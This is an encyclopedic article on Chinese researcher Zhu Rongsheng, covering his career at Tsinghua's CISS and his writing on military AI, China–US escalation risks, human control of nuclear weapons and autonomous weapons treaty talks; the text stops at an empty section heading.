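# Zhu Rongsheng: Career and Work on Artificial Intelligence and International Security

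## Education, positions and research field

Zhu Rongsheng (朱荣生, born 1991) is a Chinese international relations researcher who writes about the military uses of artificial intelligence and the rules that might restrain them. Nearly all his known work carries the name of the Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS), a think tank at Tsinghua University in Beijing, where he began as a junior researcher and later became an outside fellow. His writing is of interest mainly because CISS runs the Chinese side of unofficial talks on AI and international security with the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington. CISS counts 14 rounds since October 2019. Zhu wrote about the talks while affiliated with CISS, at a time when the Chinese and US governments had no dedicated channel of their own on military AI.

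CISS opened on 7 November 2018, according to the institutional note accompanying its *External Security Risks for China 2026* (2026). One of its two stated aims is to follow changes in world affairs and offer policy suggestions to decision-makers. Its Chinese-language reports, at least three of which Zhu wrote or co-wrote, are accordingly short papers for policymakers, not academic studies. CISS lists Da Wei as its director, with three deputies. Two of them, Chen Qi and Xiao Qian, have published with Zhu.

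### Basic concepts

Track-two dialogue means unofficial talks between experts from different countries. The participants often report to their governments, but their agreements are not binding. In *Together, The U.S. And China Can Reduce The Risks From AI* (2020), Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, and John Allen, a retired American general, use the term this way to describe the CISS–Brookings meetings.

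Military AI is AI that armed forces use, and not only in weapons. CISS's *Strategic Stability in the Age of AI* (2026) mentions intelligence analysis, early warning, command links and military decision-making alongside autonomous combat platforms. A lethal autonomous weapon is one that can select and attack people without further human action. States disagree on the exact definition, and the Chinese government would ban only a very narrow category. According to CISS's glossary of AI terms, *人工智能术语研究阶段性成果* (2024), China calls a weapon "unacceptable" only if it has at least these five features: it can kill, it carries out its whole task with no human involvement, it cannot be stopped after launch, it kills regardless of conditions or target, and it learns from its surroundings in ways that people cannot predict. A weapon that stays under human control and that people can halt at any time may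 count as acceptable.

Zhu's work draws on two older ideas from the study of war. One is the security dilemma, in which a state's steps to protect itself unintentionally make another state feel threatened. In *人工智能军事化的挑战及中美合作应对探讨*, a report on military AI and China–US cooperation, Zhu (2021) takes the concept from the political scientists John Herz, Robert Jervis and Tang Shiping. In his account, the dilemma starts with low trust and a lack of communication channels. Each side then keeps arming, and all end up less safe.

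The other idea is strategic stability, a condition in which nuclear-armed states have little incentive to strike first or enter an arms race. It depends on each side's confidence that enough of its weapons would survive an attack for it to hit back. AI software that finds missile sites more reliably could weaken that confidence.

### Publications and grants, 2020–2024

Zhu's earliest known work on the subject is a 2020 article with Chen Qi, a Tsinghua professor and deputy director of CISS. 为何担心人工智能冲击国际安全 (roughly, "Why worry that AI will disrupt international security?") took up four pages in *People's Tribune* (人民论坛), a magazine of the *People's Daily*. Zhu, Feng and colleagues (2023) cited it on a nuclear problem in *人工智能的国际安全挑战及其治理*, a journal article on AI's challenges to international security. They wrote that a state worried about its retaliatory weapons might attack an opponent's sensors,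 deceive the opponent, or use generative adversarial networks, which can produce convincing fake data. Such measures help protect the weapons but also make the state's behaviour harder to predict.

CISS's *Uncertainties* (2020), posted on 21 February, may be an English version of Chen and Zhu's work. The only evidence is its nearly identical title, since the web page lists no author. Its subtitle is about why "we" are concerned about the impact of AI on international security. The report opens with the view, generally held by scientists at the time, that AI was still "weak" and could perform only particular tasks.

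Two research grants indicate what Zhu set out to study. In the December 2021 report he credits project 2020M680492, "Research on the International Security Challenges of AI and Their Governance" (人工智能的国际安全挑战及其治理研究). He does not name the funder, but the number has the format that the China Postdoctoral Science Foundation uses for its general grants (a year, the letter M and six digits). The foundation funds postdoctoral researchers, so if the grant is from the foundation, Zhu had probably taken up a postdoctoral post by the end of 2020.

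The second grant is project 21CGJ012 of the National Social Science Fund (国家社会科学基金), the main state fund for social research in China. Its title is "Research on the International Security Challenges of AI and the Evolution of Norms" (人工智能的国际安全挑战与规范演进研究). The "21" in the number stands for 2021. The letters "CGJ" suggest a youth project (青年项目), a category for younger scholars, because Su and Jia (2025) describe their own grant, 24CGJ007, as one in *跨越核技术类比陷阱*, an article on the misuse of nuclear analogies for AI. "GJ" presumably abbreviates *guoji*, "international".

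Both project titles begin with the security challenges of AI, but the older one continues with "governance" and the newer one with "the evolution of norms". An international norm is a shared standard of what states should and should not do, whether or not it is law. Studying how norms evolve means asking who proposes them, who resists them and why some spread, which is a question more about politics than about technology. The shift was gradual and one of emphasis, since governance was already in the first title. Zhu's 2021 report, under the older grant, is mostly about dangers and closes with proposals for cooperation. The journal article of March 2023, under the newer grant, covers the dangers in its first half and rival routes to international rules in its second. It identifies the contest between power politics and moral politics as a topic for later research. Although the article belongs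 to the newer project, its title is almost word for word that of the older one.

Zhu published at least eight pieces on AI between 2020 and 2024, only two of them as sole author. His most frequent co-author was Chen Qi, with whom he wrote articles in 2020, 2022 and 2023. Feng Ziwen, of an institute for research on Portuguese-speaking countries at the City University of Macau, co-wrote the 2022 and 2023 articles with them. The 2022 article, which Chen Jiashu also co-wrote, appeared in *Computer Engineering and Applications* (计算机工程与应用), an unusual place for a scholar of international relations to publish. It is about how much AI helps armed forces identify targets and the legal risks that follow. Chen Jin, of Tsinghua's School of Economics and Management, also co-wrote the 2023 article.

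In 2023 Zhu wrote two CISS reports with a new co-author, Su Shi. The first, which had Qiao Guangyu as a third author, dealt with coalitions of states in the debate over human control of weapons. The second, *人工智能全球安全治理的发展态势与新动向* (Zhu and Su, 2023), surveyed the governance of military AI after an intergovernmental summit in The Hague. Its byline describes Su as an undergraduate in construction engineering at Chang'an University.

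Zhu's one known commentary from the autumn of that year was about internet governance rather than military affairs. In *Can Internet Governance Ensure Multilateralism?* (2023), which he wrote in English for *Science and Technology Daily*, he discussed a United Nations forum on the subject in Kyoto. He argued that rules drafted by a few countries, such as the code of conduct that Japan was then preparing with the other G7 members, may be agreed quickly but cannot represent the world. He preferred the broad consultation called for in a Chinese government white paper. His argument closely follows official Chinese policy, and the piece is closer to opinion writing than to research.

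Zhu's latest dated publication is *Opportunities in Dialogues Regarding AI*, an essay written with Xiao Qian about the unofficial talks. It came out in April 2024 on CISS's site and on China-US Focus, a website about relations between the two countries. Xiao is also vice dean of Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance.

### Job titles and their translations

These publications are also the main evidence for Zhu's career, because each gives him a job title. The titles do not quite agree.

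| Date | Where the title appears | Title |
|---|---|---|
| 14 December 2021 | CISS report by Zhu | 助理研究员 (assistant researcher) |
| March 2023 | Journal article by Zhu and colleagues | 博士后 (postdoctoral researcher) |
| 23 March 2023 | CISS report by Zhu and Su | 特约专家 (invited expert) |
| October 2023 | Commentary by Zhu, as reposted by CISS | 特约专家 in the Chinese introduction, "research associate" in the English text |
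| 26 April 2024 | Essay listing on China-US Focus | "Invited expert" |
| 28 April 2024 | The same essay by Xiao and Zhu, on CISS's site | "Non-resident Fellow" |

*Zhuli yanjiuyuan* (助理研究员), Zhu's title in 2021, is a junior rank on the Chinese research ladder, one step below associate researcher (副研究员). Tsinghua University lists Dong Ting, a colleague at CISS, at the lower rank from March 2021 and the higher one from December 2024. A *boshihou* (博士后) holds a temporary research post after a doctorate. One person can be both at once. CISS describes another of its researchers, Xu Jialun, as a "postdoctoral assistant research fellow", and Zhu probably held the same kind of position in 2021. If so, the first two rows of the table describe one job.

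In March 2023, Zhu was listed as a postdoctoral researcher in a journal article and as an invited expert in a CISS report, probably because journals publish slowly. Zhu and his co-authors submitted the article on 29 April 2022 and must have revised it later, since it mentions a meeting count as of August 2022. Its author note could date from any point between submission and publication. CISS published its report on or soon after the date it bears, so the title in the report is more current. Zhu therefore seems to have moved from staff researcher to outside expert between late April 2022 and 23 March 2023.

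From then on his Chinese title stays the same and only the English varies. CISS uses *teyue zhuanjia* (特约专家), literally "specially invited expert", for people attached to the centre whose main post may well be elsewhere. The 2024 glossary, for instance, lists Lu Chuanying as a *teyue zhuanjia* of CISS and a professor at Tongji University in Shanghai. "Invited expert" is thus a literal translation, and "non-resident fellow" is the nearest equivalent at Western think tanks. "Research associate" fits less well, because in English it suggests a junior member of staff. The page that uses it also has a Chinese introduction with the title *teyue zhuanjia*, so "research associate" is more likely a loose translation, or a leftover from his earlier rank, than evidence of a new job.

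### Education and current position

Zhu held a postdoctoral post, which implies a doctorate, but the university, year and subject of that degree are unknown. His main employer since he became an outside expert is also unknown, as is anything he may have published after April 2024. His colleagues have fuller profiles: Xu's gives the University of Chinese Academy of Social Sciences as the university that awarded his doctorate, and Dong's lists three degrees with their dates. Zhu has only a single line in the 2023 journal article, which gives his year of birth, place of origin (Beijing) and field ("AI and international security"). Academics in other fields share his name, so a thesis or paper under it cannot safely be attributed to him without a tie to CISS or to one of his co-authors.

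Zhu's connection with CISS outlasted the April 2024 essay, at least on paper. He appears as a non-resident fellow on the centre's undated staff list. Dong Ting appears there as an associate professor, a rank she reached only in December 2024, so the list dates from that month or later. Of the 17 people listed as non-resident fellows or senior fellows, only Zhu and Zheng Xiyuan have no other current or former post beside their names. The title does not prove that he left Tsinghua, because another non-resident fellow, Li Bin, is a professor at the university.

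It is harder to tell whether he still takes part in the centre's work on AI. He was not in the 14-person working group that compiled the glossary of August 2024, although he and Xiao had described the joint work on terminology four months earlier. He also did not co-write Lu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *非国家行为体滥用人工智能及其对国际安全的影响*, a CISS collection on the misuse of AI by terrorists and other non-state groups. All six of its authors had belonged to the glossary group. By 2026 the centre seems to have had a regular group of writers on AI and security that did not include him, though a fellow can advise or attend meetings without being named as an author.

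## Military AI and the risk of unintended conflict between China and the United States

Zhu's fullest treatment of China–US relations is a report whose title means roughly "The challenges of militarising AI, and how China and the United States could respond together". CISS published it on 14 December 2021, one day after Li Song, China's ambassador for disarmament, submitted a Chinese position paper on military AI to a United Nations weapons conference. The idea for the report came from the meetings with Brookings. Zhu writes that the security dilemma was not a main topic there, but that the senior soldiers and diplomats who attended were concerned, to varying degrees, that the two countries could end up in a war neither had intended. He set out to explain how AI might cause such a war.

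### General dangers of military AI

Zhu begins with dangers that would exist even if China and the United States were on good terms. One is that AI may favour the attacker. Software that sorts reconnaissance data and recognises targets makes it easier to find an enemy's missiles, and cheap, hard-to-detect drones make it easier to hit important military sites. In a crisis, a state that relies on retaliation must then choose between attacking early and losing the war. Leaders may also threaten force more freely if they wrongly believe that their sensors can always find the other side's missiles.

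Zhu's citations for this part are imprecise. He credits RAND, an American research organisation, with the idea of a choice between attacking early and losing, but his footnote lists other authors. His co-written article of March 2023 gives the missing reference, a paper by RAND (2018) on AI and the risk of nuclear war. For the claim that AI can help to recognise nuclear missile silos, he cites a study of Chinese surface-to-air missile sites, which are air defences. The technique might also work for silos, but the study is not evidence that it does.

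Military AI is also likely to spread. Zhu cites figures on drones, reporting that at least 90 countries and non-state groups owned unarmed drones and that 155 manufacturers in 33 countries made more than 230 counter-drone systems. He also mentions the Islamic State's drone attacks in northern Iraq in 2016 and the attack on Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in August 2018. The spread of drones is only a rough guide to the spread of AI, since a person can fly a drone remotely with no AI on board.

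Zhu gives two opposing views on autonomous weapons and the laws of war. The US government has argued at the United Nations that these weapons could strike more precisely and so spare civilians. Noel Sharkey of the University of Sheffield holds that they cannot tell lawful targets from unlawful ones or judge what a person intends. One might kill a civilian who has picked up a gun without meaning to use it. That would breach the principle of distinction, which requires attackers to distinguish fighters from civilians.

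Finally, AI fails in ways that its makers do not foresee. Zhu gives a civilian example, in which Google's image software labelled Black people as gorillas. In an army, biased training data could lead to bad advice for commanders. He mentions the view that armed forces are cautious and will choose safer, more predictable technology, which would limit the damage. He thinks an AI-assisted cyberattack on the systems that control nuclear weapons would be worse than bad advice.

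### Compressed decision time

Zhu argues that AI deepens the security dilemma between China and the United States in four ways: it leaves less time for decisions, the United States is putting it on offensive weapons, Washington misreads Chinese aims, and American efforts to cut technological ties are hasty. Of these, Zhu fully explains only how having less time could lead to a war that neither side wants.

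Zhu takes the idea from a 2020 article by Darrell West and John Allen, the retired general who has written about the Brookings meetings. Military planners often describe a decision in combat as a loop of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. Allen and West expected AI to leave almost no time for human judgement in this loop, a condition they called "hyperwar", and they feared its effect on a stand-off in the South China Sea.

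Zhu explains the logic only briefly, but an example can illustrate it. Suppose Chinese and American drones are shadowing each other at sea. Each navy fears that the slower side will lose its ships before it can respond, so each lets software make more of the decisions. One side's software mistakes a turn for an attack and fires, and the other side's software fires back within seconds. Officers must work out what happened using reports from the same machines, which people tend to trust too readily. By the time the two governments speak, both have losses to answer for. Both navies only wanted to protect themselves against a surprise attack, but in doing so they gave each other reason to speed up.

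The risk of unintended conflict depends heavily on how much the navies delegate to software, and it is much greater if the software can open fire as well as sort information. Software that only sorts information could give officers more time to think, and Zhu and colleagues acknowledged in 2023 that better intelligence might help stabilize a crisis.

Zhu's main evidence is a wargame, an exercise in which people play out an invented crisis. Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues described it in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), a RAND report. In Zhu's summary, China and the United States had deployed large numbers of unmanned systems in East Asia. They lost control of a crisis because they lacked communication and events moved too fast, and a limited war followed.

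Zhu's summary is right that the speed of the autonomous systems led to unintended escalation, but the setting was further from the present than it suggests. In *The Serious Side of Gaming*, a 2020 RAND interview, Wong described an imagined future in which China had become the strongest country in East Asia. The United States, Japan and South Korea were working to offset its strength, and all sides used autonomous systems. The fighting killed people, and the first deaths raised tensions sharply, although her team had wondered whether robots might simply destroy one another without anybody caring.

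Zhu also leaves out a human cause. According to RAND, players set their systems to different levels of autonomy to show resolve, so giving machines more freedom was partly a threat that people chose to make. RAND adds that machines will probably be worse than people at understanding signals, especially signals that the other side wants to de-escalate. This second point would have helped Zhu's argument, because slowing the machines down would not fix that weakness.

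The wargame shows one way such a crisis could escalate, but not how likely that is. RAND calls the study exploratory, and it deals with conventional conflict, so it offers little evidence about nuclear war. Every side had autonomous systems, so the study also offers no comparison with the same crisis fought without them. Some of these limits are common to wargames. According to an article in War on the Rocks, a defence website, organisers usually run few games, cannot control for differences between players, and give players a stronger bias toward action than real leaders have. Heath (2023), in *Wargames Can't Tell Us How to Deter a Chinese Attack on Taiwan*, warns against reusing games about combat to study the control of escalation. His warning applies less to Wong's game, which was designed to study deterrence and escalation.

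The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank in Washington, used a stricter design in early 2023. For *Algorithmic Stability*, it ran crisis games as a randomised trial with players who had at least ten years' experience in national security. The trial varied what players knew about a rival's use of AI, not the speed of the machines, so it does not answer Zhu's question. In July 2026, CISS was still asking in a podcast on strategic stability whether shorter decision cycles raise the risk of miscalculation.

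### AI on American bombers

Zhu also accuses Washington of inconsistency. Jack Shanahan, then head of the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, promised in September 2019 that humans would keep control of nuclear launch decisions. In January 2021 Ashton Carter, a former defence secretary whom Zhu mistakenly describes as still in office, said that only the president could order a nuclear strike. Yet Zhu writes that the US Air Force has put AI on the F-35 fighter and the nuclear-capable B-2 bomber to improve their targeting and their coordination with "loyal wingmen", drones that fly alongside a crewed aircraft.

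This fails as an accusation of inconsistency because targeting software on a bomber does not decide whether to use nuclear weapons, so the Air Force can install it without breaking the promise. The evidence is also thin. Zhu cites two press articles, from the *National Interest* and Fox News, and no official account of what the software does. The *National Interest* headline is about what AI "is going to" do for the two aircraft, but Zhu writes as if the Air Force had already deployed it.

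He could have made a better case from his own point about attack and defence. The risk of conflict rises if China's leaders fear that American forces could find and destroy China's missiles before China could fire back, even if they don't expect a machine to start a nuclear war. Better targeting on a stealth bomber adds to that fear, whether a person or a machine gives the order. Defense One's *Experts Say AI Could Raise the Risks of Nuclear War* (2018) reported a similar concern among experts whom RAND had convened, who thought that better analysis of intelligence could persuade countries that their nuclear forces were vulnerable and drive them to more drastic steps to keep up with the United States. The danger is greatest for a state that relies on a small arsenal. Zhu and colleagues come closer to this argument in their 2023 article, where they call the American promises weak signals because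 they avoid the question of nuclear-capable aircraft.

Even in this version, Zhu examines the weapons of only one side of the security dilemma. He lists China among the countries investing in military AI but describes no Chinese aircraft, missile or command system. Later writers have been more direct about China's ambitions. Qi (2026), of Peking University, writes in *China-U.S. Coopetition in AI's Military Applications* that both countries see AI as a key factor in the future military balance. Chai and Hsieh (2024), of a Taiwanese defence institute, argue in *The Development and Challenges of China's Military Intelligentization* that the Chinese military may reorganise its strategy around AI, though they judge that it still trails the American military.

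Access to information may explain part of the imbalance. American officials have long complained that China discloses too little about its forces, especially its nuclear build-up, for others to judge its intentions. Zhu could document American programmes because US officials and journalists discuss them in public, but he would have struggled to find as much about Chinese ones. From Washington's point of view, his method exposes the more open country to more criticism.

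The one-sidedness continued after Zhu's report. In *The Impact of the U.S. AI Militarization on China-U.S. Strategic Stability*, Ding and Jiang (2025) accuse Washington of letting AI spread from conventional to nuclear weapons. They call for global rules, but also for China to greatly improve its own AI-based combat capability. That advice would give an American planner good reason to speed up American programmes, which is the spiral Zhu had warned about.

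### Misreading and decoupling

Third, Zhu argues that the United States wrongly believes China wants to overturn the international order. He cites the American analysts Elsa Kania and Lorand Laskai on "military-civil fusion", China's policy of sharing technology between civilian industry and the armed forces. On his reading, they think Washington has mistaken this policy for a plan to absorb American research and use it to reshape the world. He concludes that such misjudgements could lead to a harsher technology war, or leave the United States with technological leadership but less security. Mistaken beliefs about intentions are a standard part of the theory, but so is the premise that states cannot be sure of each other's aims, and Zhu offers little evidence of his own that China's are harmless.

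The last point, on decoupling, fits the theory least well. Zhu describes how the Pentagon and the Interior Department grounded drones made by the Chinese company DJI, although experts had warned that the United States would be short of replacements. The Commerce Department had planned to add AI to its list of controlled technologies, but American industry objected. In September 2021 a senior official refused to give Congress the list, which was three years late. This clumsy policymaking may well have damaged trust, but Zhu does not show that either country armed itself in response.

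### Recommendations

Zhu makes three proposals. The first is restraint in developing, deploying and using weapons, with both sides agreeing on limits soon. He notes that scholars' proposals generally rule out both AI in nuclear weapons and machines that evolve by themselves and attack people on their own. Most of his specific demands are for the United States. He wants it to close the gap over nuclear-capable aircraft, and he criticises its shift from cyber defence to cyber attack. He presents China as the model, based on its own official report about how safely it manages its nuclear forces.

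Some American experts have nevertheless reached a conclusion that partly supports Zhu. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, recommended that the two countries agree not to put nuclear weapons on uncrewed systems and find ways to signal that they have lost control of one (CNAS 2024). According to Breaking Defense, participants in a wargame used for the study thought that the United States and its allies should adopt such safety measures to reduce accidents and escalation driven by algorithms, even if China refused them or accepted them and then broke its word. They did not share Zhu's view of which country was at fault.

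His second proposal is to put military AI on the agenda of official talks, where the two sides could explain documents such as the Pentagon's AI ethics principles and China's position paper. The third is joint work by scholars, including a glossary of AI terms modelled on an earlier China–US glossary of nuclear security. He reports that experts at the Brookings meetings had compared definitions and mostly agreed, though they clearly differed on a few terms. He recognises that official talks were politically uncertain, but that scholars could start on a glossary without them. CISS later produced one.

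### Human control of nuclear weapons, 2023–2026

At the end of the March 2023 article, Zhu and colleagues write that the two governments need to hold talks on AI and could discuss an agreement not to hand command and control of nuclear weapons to AI. They add that worsening relations make it hard for either side to trust the other's promises.

Twenty months later, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping endorsed part of this idea when they met in Lima on 16 November 2024. According to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024), they affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The Pakistani newspaper Dawn reported that the official Chinese summary made the same point. Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said in the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024)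 that the two countries had never made this statement before.

The Lima statement is narrower than the proposal because command and control also includes the systems that warn of an attack, carry orders and present leaders with options. Under its wording, a government could use AI in all of these as long as a person made the final decision. That person might have only minutes to decide and depend on the software's output, so the problem of compressed time would remain. The readout includes no way to verify that either side complies.

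Nothing suggests that Zhu's article led to the statement. The idea of keeping nuclear launch under human control was already common. American officials had been promising it since at least 2019, and Zhu had quoted them in 2021.

Donald Trump and Xi have since reached a broader agreement, at least by one American account. After they met in Shenzhen in November 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This would cover conventional weapons as well as nuclear ones, and so would apply to the kind of clash at sea that worried Allen and West. But "involved" is a weaker word than "control", since a person who only approves a machine's suggestion is still involved. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump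 and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted on 28 November that neither government had explained how the understanding would work.

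## Rules for autonomous weapons and who writes them

In his work on rules, Zhu examines which limits on military AI states will accept and who will draft them. His broadest treatment is a literature review he co-wrote, published in *Forum on Science and Technology in China* (中国科技论坛) in March 2023. Zhu and his colleagues compare other people's arguments without testing them. They expect the disagreements to last because most writers reason from security theory and few have done empirical work.

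### Four views of the danger

Some writers expect an arms race in which states compete for better information technology more than for larger arsenals. They think fear of falling behind will lead some states to relax safety rules or deploy untested systems. Zhu and colleagues mention the 2020 war over Nagorno-Karabakh, in which Azerbaijan's ground attack stalled and its drones then gave it the upper hand over Armenia. That success may persuade more governments to buy armed drones.

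Other writers worry more about crises. An enemy could corrupt a country's training data so that its software leads commanders into a trap. Even good advice could be dangerous, since a move no human would have thought of may surprise the opponent but also make the country's intentions harder to understand. But AI could also help inspectors monitor nuclear sites.

António Guterres, then the UN secretary-general, warned in 2019 that China and the United States could create competing worlds, each with its own internet, currency and AI. Opponents of such a split point out that the two countries' research systems depend heavily on each other. One study of scientific publications found that American output would fall considerably without Chinese collaborators.

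Sceptics think all of this is overestimated, because soldiers will not rely on machines they distrust and armed forces are slow to approve them. In the article's American example, submitting an application takes two weeks, but sharing the data needed for approval takes six months. Other departments need another six to twelve months to let the software run on their systems, and updates add several more months. The arms-race writers could accept these figures, since they expect competition to make governments cut such procedures short. The two camps disagree about how long peacetime caution would last after a serious scare, and the figures cannot settle that because they only describe peacetime procedure.

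Zhu is more cautious here than in his 2021 report on China and the United States, which mainly gave reasons for alarm. He and his co-authors concede that slow approval and conservative military culture weaken the claim that AI will upset strategic stability.

### Three routes to international rules

The article then considers who might restrain military AI. Governments could restrain themselves, as they have with nuclear and biological weapons. The United States gave up offensive biological weapons in 1969, and the American analyst Greg Allen argues that it could do so because its nuclear weapons already deterred attack. Jürgen Altmann and Frank Sauer, two German researchers, suggest pursuing a treaty, a non-binding code of conduct and a deal among the major powers at the same time. Another proposal would allow autonomous weapons for defence if they have a short range, little ammunition and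 limited autonomy. Zhu and colleagues admit that no weapon is purely defensive. Range is an especially weak test, because an army can move a short-range weapon closer to its target.

Campaigners want a ban instead. Seven non-governmental organisations founded the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots in New York in October 2012, and by the time of the article it had 151 member organisations in 63 countries. Several of its leaders had worked on the treaties against landmines and cluster munitions and hoped to repeat that success.

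Engineers and scientists may also refuse to build the weapons. In 2018 more than 3,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone video, and Google announced it would not renew the contract. Jeff Bezos, then head of Amazon, said the United States would be in trouble if its big technology companies turned the Pentagon away. Zhu and his co-authors expect nationalism and money to divide the engineers. Their corporate examples are all American, and they do not ask whether employees of a Chinese company could refuse military work so openly.

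They expect none of these routes to dominate soon, because states, campaigners and engineers hold different beliefs, act on them and influence one another in complicated ways. The routes can support each other, since campaigners and arms-control experts both want to stop military AI from upsetting strategic stability. The groups also overlap, with some engineers joining the campaigners and others joining weapons programmes. Each route also faces obstacles. Arms control between Washington and Moscow took decades to build. Campaigners cannot say exactly which technology they want banned, and a broad ban might also hold back civilian AI. Governments can deflect moral pressure by publishing principles, promising restraint, arguing that better machines will comply with the law more reliably, or putting the weapons in the deep sea, far from civilians. The forecast is plausible, but it would be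 hard to prove wrong because it gives no date and no measure of dominance.

### The comparison with landmines

Zhu and colleagues explain why the campaign against landmines may be a poor model. A treaty can name mines because they are recognisable objects, but states still dispute what counts as a lethal autonomous weapon, and China's own definition is so narrow that a ban based on it would cover very little. Mines also had documented victims, and casualty figures and photographs turned public opinion against them. Zhu and colleagues saw no clear evidence that autonomous weapons had caused a humanitarian disaster. Autonomous weapons are also more useful in war than mines, which makes governments less willing to give them up.

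The point about definitions is stronger than the point about victims. States banned blinding laser weapons in 1995, before any army had used them widely, so states can ban a weapon before it causes mass casualties. That ban was easier to agree on because the weapon was easy to identify and armies could manage without it.

The evidence has also changed since the article came out. The Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* (2026) notes that recent conflicts have involved AI-enabled drones and targeting platforms with significant autonomous functions. Harm from such weapons is still harder to document than harm from mines, because a drone's wreckage may not show whether a person or a program chose the target, and armies have reason to keep the software's records secret.

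Public opinion is less of an obstacle than Zhu suggests. In their March 2023 report for CISS, Zhu and Su write that a ban on military AI seems to lack sufficient public support. They then cite a 2021 Ipsos survey in which 61.3% of respondents across 28 countries opposed lethal autonomous weapons and 21.5% supported them. Opposition was 55% in the United States and 42% in China, and India was the only country where a majority approved. The survey does not refute Zhu and Su, since people can dislike a weapon without pressing their government about it, but it suggests that the public's lack of urgency is a bigger problem for campaigners than disagreement.

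The journal article also makes the more practical proposal of regulating situations instead of technologies. States could agree, for example, on how AI weapons may attack troops stationed near a dam whose collapse would flood civilians downstream. States wouldn't have to define autonomy for such a rule, but they would need a way to check compliance. The authors see a problem with this because a state could secretly corrupt an enemy's data to make its own military sites appear civilian. They leave the problem to scholars and governments.

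### Coalitions over "human control"

The main forum for a treaty is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN agreement whose members have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014. Zhu studied these talks with Su Shi and Qiao Guangyu, who publishes in English as Guangyu Qiao-Franco and teaches international relations at Radboud University in the Netherlands. Unlike the journal article, *致命性自主武器全球治理中“人类控制”的联盟政治* (Zhu, Qiao-Franco and Su 2023) presents its own evidence, drawn from 21 interviews with members of national delegations, notes from six meetings and the documents that states submitted.

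They identify two opposing coalitions. One includes the United States, Britain, Australia, Canada and Japan, which submitted their first joint paper in June 2021, and South Korea, which joined them the next year. This coalition favours voluntary "good practices" such as testing, training and human supervision. The United States originally preferred the phrase "human judgement" to "human control" and held that no single standard of judgement fits every situation.

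The other coalition wants a binding treaty. Six countries, including Costa Rica, Peru and the Philippines, formed it in 2021 because they thought the Non-Aligned Movement, a much larger group of mostly developing states, was too slow. The coalition had 13 members by December 2022. Its members would prohibit weapons that put people at risk of being targeted and would require the rest to be predictable, reliable and explainable.

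The report gives three reasons for the split. The first is military capacity. Rich countries have weapons programmes to protect, while countries that expect to fall further behind gain more from a ban. Citing Zhu's 2022 article on military target recognition (人工智能军事目标识别的赋能效度和合规风险初探), Zhu and Su argue that target recognition software needs large amounts of good reconnaissance data, which small states cannot easily collect. Without such data, these states also struggle to judge the weapons they buy.

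Diplomatic resources matter too, since some poorer countries sent only one delegate or an intern to the talks, and some skipped sessions. Those that wanted more influence turned to campaign groups for expertise and sometimes appointed the groups' staff as advisers to their delegations. The last reason is that weaker states fear autonomous weapons will be tested on them, as other weapons were in the past. The United States, Britain and France tested nuclear weapons in the Pacific, and a Russian general said in 2017 that his country had tried out more than 200 weapons in Syria.

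These explanations are reasonable, but they have less support than 21 interviews would provide, because the report cites only two, both from April 2017, four years before either coalition submitted a joint paper. Those two can show that officials from some countries resented the technological leaders or gave the subject low priority, but not why particular governments later chose a coalition.

The report with Zhu also leaves China out of its analysis, apart from briefly mentioning the country's 2021 position paper near the end. China belongs to neither coalition, and its position is hard to classify. In *Weaponised Artificial Intelligence and Chinese Practices of Human–Machine Interaction*, Qiao-Franco and Bode (2023) found "many shades of grey" in China's understanding of how people and machines should interact, although Beijing has repeatedly supported a legal ban.

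Zhu may have written another paper with Qiao-Franco. In December 2022 CISS posted the abstract of *China's Artificial Intelligence Ethics Policy Development in an Emergent Community of Practice* (2022) without naming its authors. According to the abstract, China's approach to AI ethics comes from a fairly stable, government-led circle of officials, academics and companies. Qiao-Franco (2023) gave a talk with nearly the same abstract, *A community-of-practice approach to understanding Chinese policymaking on AI ethics*, under her name alone. Zhu was working with her at the time and had held a post at CISS until shortly before, so he is a likely co-author, but neither page confirms it.

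According to the "human control" report, Zhu was a young researcher (青年研究员) in the strategic planning department of Qiyuan Laboratory (启元实验室) in January 2023. His other bylines omit this employer. He was still a postdoctoral fellow at CISS in August 2022, when the centre posted a commentary by Zhu and Chen (2022), *Building "AI for Good" Community with Shared Future*, so he probably changed jobs in late 2022. Whether he is still at the laboratory is unknown.

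### The treaty talks in 2026

Zhu, Qiao-Franco and Su thought the CCW might produce a new protocol on autonomous weapons, but probably without strict requirements for human control. A protocol looked closer for a time in 2026. Løvold (2026) reported in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* that Elmer Schialer, an ambassador from Peru, one of the 13, had proposed 15 days of negotiations in each of the next two years and a draft by 2028. On 29 October, 163 countries voted for a UN resolution on autonomous weapons.

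The CCW's review conference in November nevertheless failed to open treaty negotiations. Russia blocked the agenda on the first day and later refused to accept the word "negotiate" in the final report, according to Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026). States agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", without deciding whether it would be binding. The 128 parties will keep talking until 2028, according to Stanciuc's *'You cannot hold a machine accountable'* (2026).

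This outcome fits Zhu's expectation that campaigners would not prevail soon, but not his picture of a divide between rich and poor countries. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a treaty, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), which relays reporting by the *Guardian*. Four of the seven are rich. The CCW's consensus rule, which lets a single government block an agreement, explains the deadlock better.

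Supporters of a landmine ban faced the same rule, so they negotiated their treaty outside the CCW and completed it in 1997 without the United States, Russia or China. Zhu and colleagues do not discuss this part of the precedent. Campaigners against autonomous weapons could also negotiate outside the CCW, but their treaty would probably not bind the countries with the most advanced programmes.

### REAIM and the claim that the West excludes China

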